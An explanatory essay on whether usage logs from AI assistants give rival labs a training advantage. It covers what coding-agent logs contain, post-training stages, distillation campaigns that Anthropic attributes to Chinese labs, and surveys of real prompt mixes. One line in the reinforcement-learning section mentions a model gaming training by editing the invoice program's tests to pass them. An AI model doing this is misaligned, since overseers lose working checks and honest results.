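# Do Usage Logs from Deployed AI Assistants Give Rival Labs a Training Advantage?

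## What usage logs contain and how labs train on prompts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot run on large language models, systems that take in text and predict, piece by piece, what should follow. The companies that handle a request to an assistant can store the input, the output and what the person did next in a record called a usage log. Companies keep logs to fix faults and catch abuse, and some also train new models on them. A lab (an organisation that develops models) can invent practice tasks for its model, pay people to write them or take them from public tests, but logs contain the tasks that people actually brought to an assistant. Observers disagree about how much these real tasks are worth, and in particular about whether a rival lab could train a better model with such logs than without them.

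### One request to a coding assistant

Suppose a developer is working on an invoicing program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to open files and run commands, as well as answering in words. The developer types, "totals are off by a cent again, can you look".

The user's words are a tiny part of what the model receives. The agent adds a system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave), definitions of the tools the model may use, and facts such as the date and the working directory. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each time with a 21-character test prompt and an empty directory. The latest Claude Code request in their collection was 74,078 characters long. Tool definitions made up 77% of it, the system prompt 13%, and the test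 prompt 0.03%. A 700-character prompt would still have been only about 1%. Nearly everything else was Anthropic's text, which was much the same for every user of that release and so didn't show what any of them wanted. Separating the user's text from the agent's takes some care, because Google's and Alibaba's agents put some of their own text into messages labelled "user".

The model's first response is often a tool call, such as searching the project for "round" or opening a file. The agent runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and returns to the model for the next step. Repository context arrives file by file in this way, so the log contains the code the model received and not necessarily the whole project. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions for *AgentLogs*, including failures, from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and counted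 an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. Each log contains the prompt, the model's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result.

Say the agent now rounds each line of the invoice, runs the tests and reports success. The developer writes back, "no, round once at the end, and leave the tax code alone". The agent tries again, and the developer commits the edit (saves it to the project's permanent history). Corrections like this are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back (by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken) on about half of their prompts, according to a language model's labels. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into commits.

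Users can also just leave, and it is hard to tell from a log whether they were satisfied or gave up. Abandoned sessions can also be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues point out that their dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because the logging tool publishes sessions along with commits, so their success figures are probably too high.

### Who can see the request

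Up to four companies may handle an AI assistant's usage data: the maker of the app, a router, the company that runs the model and the company that developed it. When a developer uses Claude Code directly, Anthropic fills most of these roles. In other arrangements, each company sees a different part of the data.

The app maker usually sees the most, because the user's reaction happens inside its program. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, assembles the final prompt on its own servers even when customers use their own account with a model developer, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If the customer turns privacy mode off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and train on them. GitHub publishes a fuller list of what it may use from Copilot, its coding assistant. Since 24 April 2026, the list has covered inputs, the code around the cursor,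 file names, repository structure, thumbs up or down, and outputs that the user accepted or modified. It applies to individual users who do not opt out, but not to business accounts. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on prompts and code snippets that arise while someone is working in one, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

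A router passes requests from many users to many models and passes the answers back. OpenRouter, a large router, does not store the text of prompts and answers unless customers opt in, with narrow exceptions for abuse and child-safety cases. Customers who let it use their prompts and answers get a 1% discount. OpenRouter always keeps metadata such as the length of each request, and it states that it "has never sold or licensed prompt data". A router can see the developer's correction about rounding, because the correction is sent with the next request, but it cannot directly see what the developer then does in the editor. The same is true of resellers, which are routers that sell access to models without authorisation.

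A lab may not have the usage logs of its own model when another company runs it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for its own customers. AWS's *Data retention* documentation states that AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days, may have its staff review them, and does not share them with Anthropic.

Even when customers send a request directly to a developer, the developer may not keep it or train on it. Anthropic requires business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30-day retention, which it considers essential for detecting attacks that unfold over several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to detect such patterns without retaining the text. Both measures concern security. On training, OpenAI's *How your data is used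 to improve model performance* states that by default the company does not train on data from its business products or its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models.

### What a prompt does in each stage of training

A lab first trains a model on trillions of words of general text. The resulting model completes text and does little else. In *Lecture 1* of his course, Nathan Lambert describes prompting a Llama model at this stage with the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training is everything the lab does afterwards to shape such a model into an assistant or agent. It has three classic stages, and each uses prompts differently.

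Supervised fine-tuning needs a prompt and a good answer. Training adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It minimises the sum of −log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) over the tokens of the answer. The prompt only provides context for predicting those tokens, and the model learns to give similar answers to similar requests.

Learning from preferences needs one prompt and two answers to it, with a judgment about which is better. The lab typically uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The scores have to fit the rule

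P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where x is the prompt and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of two points gives the better answer about 88%.

In reinforcement learning, the lab supplies prompts without answers. It draws a prompt from a dataset, lets the model make its own attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The aim is to maximise the average score r(x, y) over prompts x from the dataset D and attempts y from the model, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. D determines the prompt distribution, which is the mix of requests by subject, difficulty, length and form. Training raises the average score on the prompts in D and may well improve the model on other requests too, but the formula doesn't include those requests.

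The score can come from a reward model or, if the answer is checkable, from a program. A coding agent needs an environment as well as a prompt, which is a task with the files, tools and grader needed to attempt and score it. For the invoice problem, that means a copy of the program from before the fix, a way to run it, and a test that computes the right total. The log contains only the request and some fragments of code, so somebody has to build the rest.

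OpenAI's InstructGPT made this three-stage recipe standard in 2022, using roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, by Lambert's count. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert judges that synthetic data has since largely replaced human-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models write better answers than most people do at that scale. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, several labs in 2026, including DeepSeek and Xiaomi, train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and code and then merge them into one general model. The general model makes its own attempts, and training moves its choice of each token towards what the relevant specialist would have chosen. This merging step needs prompts, which a model can also write, but no stored answers.

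### Prompt, answer and reaction

The log of the invoice session contains three things a lab could train on. One is the prompt. A rival lab could give "totals are off by a cent again" to its own model, build an environment around it and score the attempts, without looking at what Claude did.

The log also contains Claude's answer, which consists of its tool calls, edits and explanations. A rival that trains its own model to reproduce these is doing distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Specialists sometimes use the word more narrowly, for matching all the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to each possible next token. They also use it for a lab merging its own specialist models, and in the Interconnects conversation Lambert calls the term "horribly overloaded". Lambert also notes that developers of closed models have stopped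 returning the full reasoning behind an answer, so the logs lack the part a rival most wants for distillation.

Logs also record users' reactions, such as corrections, accepted edits and commits, which can serve as grades. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment at $1 to $10 or more, and that of a model's judgment at less than a cent, whereas users react for free. But their reactions are awkward to use for preference training. It calls for two answers to the same prompt, and a log mostly contains one answer followed by the user's reaction.

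Since one log can contain prompts, answers and user reactions, people easily credit one with the value of another. If a rival trains on 100,000 such sessions and its model gets better at repairing code, the improvement alone doesn't show which of the three caused it. If the gain came from the answers, the rival could have learned as much by sending Claude prompts it had made up. If it came from the prompts, the rival could have thrown the answers away. If it came from the reactions, a log from a router, which lacks the accepted edits, would have been worth less than one from an app maker. Lambert describes the same uncertainty inside the labs. He reports that they treat human preference data as a moat, an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome, but adds that it "could be more from prompt distributions, implicit feedback".

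### Real, benchmark-derived and synthetic prompts

The developer's complaint about the totals is a real prompt, meaning one written by someone using an assistant for their own purpose. Training prompts about the same fault could also come from two other sources, but they would probably be worded differently.

A benchmark-derived prompt comes from a test set or academic dataset, or imitates one. Here it might be a bug report: "Invoice.total() returns 10.01 instead of 10.00 when a discount applies. Steps to reproduce: ..." The best-known source of such tasks is SWE-bench, a test for coding agents. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes it as pairing 2,294 real GitHub issues with their codebases and regression tests. People wrote those issues for other developers, and the benchmark's makers chose which ones to include.

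A synthetic prompt is one that a model writes. For the invoice example, the model might write, "The function compute_total rounds each line item before summing. Change it to round once, on the sum, and keep the function's signature unchanged." *SWE-at-Scale* presents one such method, which learns from past bug fixes to generate new tasks, along with the means to run and check them. The line between real and synthetic prompts is not sharp, because a model can also use real prompts as seeds for synthetic ones.

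These examples are invented, and how much the three kinds of prompt differ in practice would have to be measured, but they show what to look for. The synthetic prompt includes the function, the cause and the fix, while the example of a real prompt includes none of these. The developer mentions what they want done about the tax code only in the second message, after the agent has made a mistake.

### Two senses of "distinctive"

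People who call usage logs a distinctive advantage may mean that the logs are exclusive, because only one lab has them, or that they are irreplaceable, because other labs could not get the same improvement by spending money or using synthetic data.

Logs can be exclusive to one lab and still be replaceable. A lab with the only popular assistant for tax returns would hold logs that nobody else had, but if accountants could write prompts that trained a model just as well, a rival could simply pay them to do it. Logs might also be irreplaceable without giving any lab an advantage, if every large lab has millions of users and collects plenty of its own. A rival that buys or steals another lab's logs ends their exclusivity, but if the logs were replaceable, it only saves money on contractors and computing.

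## Three views on what usage logs are worth to a rival

Much of the public argument about usage logs has been part of a wider debate over why some Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. People who accept the accusation still disagree about what those labs lacked. Some think they lacked data from real use and collected the exchanges as a substitute. Others think they wanted Claude's answers and used the prompts only to get them. Some people who train models think both camps overestimate what a lab can gain from another company's model.

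The disagreement affects how buyers would price a log. Some would pay for the requests and others for the answers. A buyer who thought neither was decisive would first ask how much it would cost to turn the sessions into tasks for training a model.

### Usage data is scarce

Kevin Xu (2026), in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, starts from the fact that the three labs Anthropic accused are all independent companies. Xu writes a technology newsletter and had just visited most of China's leading labs, including those three. Anthropic named none of the strong labs inside China's large technology firms, such as Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan. Those labs can draw on data from real use in the rest of the company, much as Google can train its Gemini models on YouTube, but an independent lab has no sister businesses to supply such data.

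It can't easily buy a replacement either. American labs pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate data. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told his group it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. He also disputes the common idea that China's large population gives it a data advantage in the general knowledge and office work on which labs train large models, though he grants it one in manufacturing and supply chains.

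Xu regards distillation as a data strategy, a quick fix for labs that have neither user data nor good vendors. He predicts that if American companies stopped it, the independent labs would suffer a temporary setback and the labs inside large firms would suffer less.

The argument explains Anthropic's list well, but it doesn't show that usage logs are what the independent labs lack. Xu uses "usage data" in a much wider sense. His examples include YouTube, video from ByteDance and data from Xiaomi's hardware, none of which records a person asking an assistant to do something. He also says the three labs were after reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. These traces are part of the model's output, and the labs wrote their own prompts to get them, which suggests that they weren't short of prompts.

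The list is also weak evidence, because it has only three names and Xu allows that labs inside large firms may distil without Anthropic having caught them. One well-documented case of such a lab distilling on a large scale would break the pattern. Independent labs may also have a different reason to distil. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that they are short of chips. A lab that has money but can't spend it on hardware can pay to generate training data with another company's model, which runs on that company's chips.

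Even if Xu is right about the shortage, it may not last. He says the lack of a data industry is not a hard problem to solve, since the business has low margins and is easy to enter. A month later, there were signs that such an industry was forming. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, recalled that Chinese labs had seemed to use remarkably little outside data when the two visited in April. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of labs wanting to buy data. Brand warned against putting too much weight on what the labs had told them in April. But if vendors can fill the gap, usage data was scarce but replaceable.

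### The data flywheel

An older argument for usage data concerns labs with many users. In *moats in ml*, the investor Tunguz describes a loop in which engineers learn a model's strengths and weaknesses from a growing number of queries and improve the product, which attracts more users, who send more queries. People in the industry call this a data flywheel because each turn makes the next one easier.

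In *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* (2024), Jeroen Van Hautte, co-founder of the software company TechWolf, forecast that usage data would be the source of a lasting lead in AI. He argued by elimination. Competitors copied technical breakthroughs within months, money had not given any lab a lasting lead either, and the leading labs had already trained on most of the suitable public text. That left the record of how people query and guide models, which could show a lab where its model struggled. He compared this to Google's search engine, which first pulled ahead with a clever way of ranking public pages and then, he argued, stayed ahead by learning from its users. He also cited testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Microsoft's search engine was worse than Google's because of data.

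Van Hautte expected companies that owned the places where people chat to pull ahead before the end of 2024. He thought OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta were likely to win, and that Mistral and Cohere might lose out. But he admitted that nobody had yet made the loop from usage data to better models work. OpenAI had over 100 million monthly users, but GPT-4's improvements since its release looked gradual to him.

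The forecast failed in this simple form, because a large audience was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for building a strong model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The score put the model about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google and Meta. Meta had the apps Van Hautte was counting on, with more than 3 billion daily users, while Chinese labs, as Brand points out, don't have many users. Van Hautte also didn't include Anthropic among his winners.

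Xu could answer that Moonshot made up for its lack of users by distilling from a lab that had them. Usage data could then still be valuable, but it would not make a lead permanent, because a rival could catch up without users of its own.

The comparison with search also has a weakness, because a coding assistant rarely gets the same task twice and a developer's silence is hard to interpret. A search engine receives the same query thousands of times, so counting which results people click directly measures how good the ranking is. Van Hautte's claim that more logs lead to a better model comes from search, and it is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

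### The case for router logs

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes about routers, which neither Xu nor Van Hautte discusses. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers known as transfer stations, which offer Claude far below Anthropic's price. Several Chinese developers have said that these resellers use the low prices to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. If so, somebody is paying for the logs, but Qian writes that nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell them, or who the buyers are.

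She argues that coding agents' logs are valuable because they contain long chains of reasoning, real engineering decisions, context from the repository (the project's store of code) and outputs that a human has verified. She thinks this makes them ideal for supervised fine-tuning on real engineering work and, where the reasoning is complete, for distilling that reasoning into smaller models.

The list mixes several kinds of value. The reasoning is part of the model's answer, and developers of closed models now mostly withhold it. Repository context could help somebody build an environment. Human verification is a user's reaction, much of which never passes through a router. The engineering decisions are closest to what makes real prompts special, since a developer reveals them by asking for one thing and ruling out another, but Claude makes many of those decisions too. *Inside the Gray Market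 for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes between users' requests, which make good training data for new models, and the responses, which labs can train other models to mimic. A sale of logs would therefore show that someone wanted them, but not whether the buyer wanted the requests or the responses.

Qian, Xu and Van Hautte all have reasons to think that data from real use is hard to get. None of them compares a model trained on real prompts with one trained on invented prompts. Without that comparison, a rival can't tell whether it needs the logs or whether realistic invented prompts would be enough.

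### The answers carry the value

Anthropic's description of the campaigns implies that prompts matter little, though Anthropic never argues this. It accuses the three labs of extracting Claude's capabilities and mentions prompts mainly as tools for doing so. According to Anthropic, the prompts looked unlike normal use because they arrived in huge numbers, concentrated on a few skills and followed repetitive templates. It gives the example of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times.

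The template is easy to tell apart from a real request such as "totals are off by a cent again, can you look". A lab learns nothing about users from prompts it wrote itself, so sending Claude templates would have been a strange way to collect real requests. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This also suggests that MiniMax wanted better answers to the prompts it already had, which a new version of Claude could provide.

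American officials describe the problem in similar terms. A White House memorandum of April 2026 refers to industrial-scale campaigns "to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", and a bill that a House committee approved the day before refers to the unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes both. According to the report, a model's responses reflect its intelligence, so training another model on them makes that model more capable, and a developer can choose which abilities to improve by choosing what to ask.

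Answers could be worth a lot to a rival because a stronger model produces correct ones in far fewer attempts. Suppose a rival's model solves a certain programming problem 1% of the time. It will need 100 attempts on average to produce one correct solution, and about 300 to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If Claude solves the problem 80% of the time, the rival can get a correct solution from Claude with the same prompt in 1.25 attempts on average. If fine-tuning on many such solutions then raises the rival model's success rate on similar problems to 20%, the model will succeed about once in every five attempts, and reinforcement learning on those problems will take far less compute. CNAS describes this as a cycle, in which a model that starts reinforcement learning with more skill solves harder problems and learns more from them.

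CNAS lists four things a lab can get from a stronger model: synthetic data, reasoning traces, help with cleaning a dataset, and grades for another model's attempts. A rival would find little of the last two in ordinary usage logs, because most users rarely ask Claude to remove duplicates from a training set or grade another model's work. Direct access to Claude is therefore more useful than logs of other people's use, at least for a lab that knows what it wants to ask. Claude can even write the prompts. Anthropic reports that some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. The labs behind them evidently wanted more tasks but were willing to accept synthetic ones.

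CNAS's main evidence that distillation works is that well-funded companies in a competitive market keep doing it. It also cites remarks by Chinese researchers, limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI showing that distilled models improved on particular benchmarks, and the weak data industry that Xu describes. The companies' behaviour isn't strong evidence, because sending prompts to Claude is cheap compared with training a large model. Zvi remarks that Moonshot would clearly distil even if it helped only a little.

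CNAS concedes that nobody outside the labs can properly measure the effect of distillation. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on tests of abstract reasoning, but that could be because science and coding are easier to distil, or because labs with limited resources concentrate on skills that make money.

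Anthropic's evidence is also biased, because it recognises distillation partly by how unnatural the prompts look. If a lab replayed real requests bought from a reseller, its traffic would look much more like that of ordinary customers, and Anthropic would be less likely to notice it. The known campaigns therefore probably overstate how far labs rely on templates. They show that some labs found invented prompts good enough to use, but real ones might have worked better.

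### Neither is decisive

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who cover open models for Interconnects, think people on all sides exaggerate what a lab gains from another company's model. Lambert has also helped build Olmo, a family of fully open models.

Lambert and Brand say that a model's strong capabilities come from reinforcement learning, whereas labs use distilled answers mainly earlier, in supervised fine-tuning and the training just before it. In those earlier stages, a model picks up its manner, which is why some Chinese models say they are Claude, and begins to learn how to act in a new domain. Lambert thinks a million agent sessions from Claude or GPT would have brought a lab much closer to the leaders in earlier years than they would now, because reinforcement learning now supplies more of the final performance.

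Stored answers don't fit into that later stage, because the model learns from its own attempts and Claude's solution to the invoice problem isn't one of them. Interconnects adds that generating attempts takes most of the computing in this kind of training. A lab with Claude's logs would still have to do that computing itself.

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery has argued the opposite, that distillation becomes more important as reinforcement learning grows because a lab can use the strongest models as graders. CNAS makes a related point, that judging whether a model has correctly converted a whole codebase to another language takes great ability, unlike checking a sum. Lambert objects that a large training run involves millions of attempts, and he recalls a figure of 20 to 40 million for one at the American lab Thinking Machines. Sending each attempt to a model like Claude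 Fable 5 would be slow and extremely expensive, and a lab's own tailored grader might do just as well.

Anthropic's findings fit his objection. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, including those for other purposes, totalled about 150,000, less than 1% of the attempts in a run of that size. The objection is weaker for small, specialised runs, and it doesn't apply when a lab uses a strong model once to pick the best examples for supervised fine-tuning.

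More surprisingly, Lambert claims that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts, one of the main public datasets for teaching models to reason, uses answers from QwQ-32B, a small model that Lambert calls ancient. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve such datasets by substituting answers from stronger models, but he says they haven't found a way to make it work. He has tried it too. He isn't sure that Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model any smarter. This may be because earlier training had already shaped the student models around data from Qwen, the family QwQ belongs to, making QwQ's answers easier for them to learn from. Interconnects also mentions many cases in which a teacher's outputs made the student worse.

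This counts against CNAS's premise that responses pass on the intelligence behind them, since an excellent answer for a user may be poor training data for a particular model. But the failures come from open research, mostly on modest models, and Lambert suspects that Chinese labs have found methods he would love to know about. Brand doubts that anyone will publish a direct comparison of answers from the latest Claude with those from an open model two generations older. A lab that did so would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning.

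Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters an unfamiliar domain, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. A lab could collect some prompts, get a leading model's answers and use them to start its own training. He thinks this might gain the lab a few months in that domain. In mathematics and coding, where labs on both sides already have elaborate training programmes, he expects distillation to help much less.

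He argues that the constraint on labs there is the supply of problems that come with environments, are hard for current models, and teach real skill instead of rewarding tricks. One such trick would be to pass the invoice program's tests by editing them.

The difficulty has to fall within a certain range, because many forms of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt gets the same score, the comparison teaches the model nothing. Suppose a lab makes 16 attempts at a problem that its model solves with probability p, and marks each one right or wrong. The chance that all 16 get the same mark is

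p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

At p = 50% this almost never happens, but at p = 1% or p = 99% it happens 85% of the time. A log full of requests that a model handles easily is therefore poor training material, even if the requests are real. Logs do contain failures, as the frequent corrections in Baumann and colleagues' collection show, but a lab has to find the suitable ones and then build a grader for each.

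### Lambert's concession

One point in Lambert's case against distillation helps the other side. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that labs have used about a million prompts with high-quality answers for supervised fine-tuning, and that getting the prompts is now "often the hardest part", especially prompts with carefully designed environments for the reinforcement learning that follows.

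The remark is evidence that prompts are not interchangeable. A model can quickly write a million programming questions, so if any prompts would do, nobody would find getting them the hardest part. People who believe that usage data is valuable can use the remark to support one of their premises, that labs are short of good prompts.

Lambert's argument doesn't support their conclusion. Lambert doesn't say that good prompts must come from users, and a log contains no ready-made environments. If commissioning a realistic coding task cost $20 and building its environment cost another $500, a rival that got the task free from a log would save less than 4%. These figures are invented, but the saving is small whenever the environment makes up most of the cost.

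The concession matters more when a lab can train without an environment. Logs provide both prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert thinks this stage contributes less than it used to. Merging specialist models into one also requires prompts, but it doesn't require stored answers or a grader for each task. Lambert expects labs to rely more on this technique. If they do, a large and varied collection of real requests could become more useful even as stored answers become less useful.

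Labs may need some human material to keep synthetic prompts varied. Critics of synthetic data often warn that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety, starting with rare facts and styles. Lambert calls this worry outdated, but one of the remedies he lists is to mix in real or human data. A modest amount might be enough, and paid writers could supply it.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the size of these influences. Zvi quotes the researcher Gavin Leech's guess that 15% of Kimi K3's outsized benchmark gains came from distillation from Claude. Leech attributes only 3 of those 15 points to copying Claude's outputs, and the other 12 to using leading models to grade or select Moonshot's own data. He attributes another 25% of the gains to tuning the model for benchmarks and 20% to "usemaxxing and shallow generalisation". He doesn't define usemaxxing, but by analogy it would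 mean tuning a model for its most common uses. A lab would need to know what those uses are, and usage logs are an obvious source. This is one person's guess about one model, but it shows that someone can consider distillation minor and still give real usage a larger role.

### Four questions of fact

The three positions differ on four questions that evidence could answer. The table gives the answer that supporters of each position need.

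| | Usage data is scarce | The answers carry the value | Neither is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do real prompts differ from benchmark-derived and synthetic ones? | Yes, in ways that are hard to imitate | Either answer will do | Perhaps, but difficulty and environments matter more |
| Does training on real prompts make a better model? | Yes, even when the answers come from the same source | Only slightly; better answers help much more | Somewhat, but less than more reinforcement learning |
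| Who can get real prompts? | Few labs, or only at high cost | Either answer will do, if rivals can query the strongest models | Most serious labs can get enough |
| Does access show in the gap between labs? | Yes, labs with more real prompts do better than similar labs | The gap depends on access to stronger models' answers | Neither kind of access explains much of it |

Usage data is irreplaceable only if real prompts contain something that imitations lack and that training can use. A difference between real prompts and tidy ones isn't enough to make logs valuable. Real requests might be shorter, vaguer and full of typing errors, but a model trained on tidy prompts might still handle them well. A lab might also show a model a few hundred real requests and have it write a million convincing imitations.

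To test these views, a researcher would have to vary the prompts and the teacher separately. They could train one model on real prompts and another on synthetic prompts, with the same teacher answering both sets, and compare the models on real tasks. Then they could keep the prompts the same and change the teacher. A large effect from changing the prompts would support Xu and Qian, and a large effect from changing the teacher would support Anthropic and CNAS. Lambert and Brand would expect both effects to be small compared with the effect of further reinforcement learning in good environments.

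Wide access to logs could weaken the case made by those who value them most. If resellers really do sell Claude's logs to any lab that pays, the logs may be very useful without giving any buyer an advantage over the others. All the buyers would improve, which would shrink Anthropic's lead over them.

The gap between labs is the hardest evidence to interpret, because the labs with the most users also tend to have the most money and chips. One way to test the views is to compare what each predicts would happen if American companies succeeded in blocking distillation. Xu would expect independent Chinese labs to fall behind those inside large firms. Supporters of the answers view would expect every lab that had relied on Claude to fall behind, whoever owned it. Lambert and Brand would expect little change in mathematics and coding, and a delay of a few months in domains new to the labs.

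## How real prompts differ from benchmark and synthetic ones

Two labs, a model-routing service and a university have sorted millions of real requests by subject, and their results differ widely. The difference is clearest for programming, which ranges from less than 5% of real use to more than 50%.

The high figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The team, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had no access to the text. OpenRouter ran one of Google's automatic classifiers on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had opted in. The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. By these labels, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% in November, although the labels were only consistent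 from May.

Counting tokens overstates how common programming is, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming takes half the tokens, it makes up only a fifth to a quarter of the requests. A single coding task can also produce dozens of requests as the agent works through its tool calls. The classifier may also mislabel requests, because a coding agent's request usually opens with thousands of characters of standing instructions. If OpenRouter passed those to the classifier, the label describes the agent and not what the user wanted. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately developers, and the study misses use of labs' own apps, companies' internal systems, and models that people run on their own machines.

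The low figure comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts into 23 categories. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) found in the published files that programming, mathematics and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of requests in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, had the largest share at 28.1%. Writing made up 21.4%, and less than a third of all requests concerned work.

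According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use because it leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the missing programmers have probably moved to Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also excludes people who deleted their accounts or opted out of training. The sample is therefore closer to the chats OpenAI could train on than to everything people type into ChatGPT.

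Claude falls in between. For its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February. Coding was the top application at 35%, according to the technology site The Decoder. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Those figures exclude Claude Code.

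| Requests counted | Period | Unit | Share for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter traffic | November 2025 | Tokens | More than 50% |
| Claude | February 2026 | Conversations | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversations | About a sixth, including other technical work |
| Personal ChatGPT accounts | September 2026 | Messages | 4.6%, including mathematics and data analysis |

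Real use varies between assistants, so there is no single mix for a benchmark to match, and a rival can learn only so much from any one company's logs. On OpenRouter, programming and technology account for more than 80% of Claude's tokens, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often account for more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. A lab that bought Claude's router logs would learn a lot about how people use assistants for programming but hardly anything about how they use them for role-play.

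The method used to classify conversations can affect the results as much as the choice of people studied. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* drew on a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of 73,852 people in the United States, and analysed 3.4 million of them. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2%. Another analysis used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support, and found a share of 22%. The project is independent of the labs, but its panel consists of people willing to share their chats with researchers.

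What people ask for also changes over the year. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break. Requests are spread across many tasks, and the ten most common made up only 19% of Claude's traffic in February. Benchmark makers fix their questions in advance and often keep to one subject, such as repairing code in SWE-bench, so any one benchmark covers a small part of this variety.

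### Tasks that users don't bring

Logs contain only the tasks that people thought worth giving to an assistant. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, against an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding is that scientists turn to AI mostly for work it can already do well, and less for what they consider their hardest problems.

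Another group of scientists used a different assistant mainly for reading and writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and found that these two tasks accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The two companies categorized the work differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, a lab that planned its training for scientists from one log would set different priorities from a lab that used the other.

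Users' preference for tasks the assistant already does well is a problem for a lab that wants to use logs for reinforcement learning. The most useful problems for that training are ones the model solves some of the time, and users have little reason to keep asking for things the assistant gets wrong. Benchmark makers can choose hard problems on purpose, so a good benchmark may have a more useful level of difficulty for training than a log.

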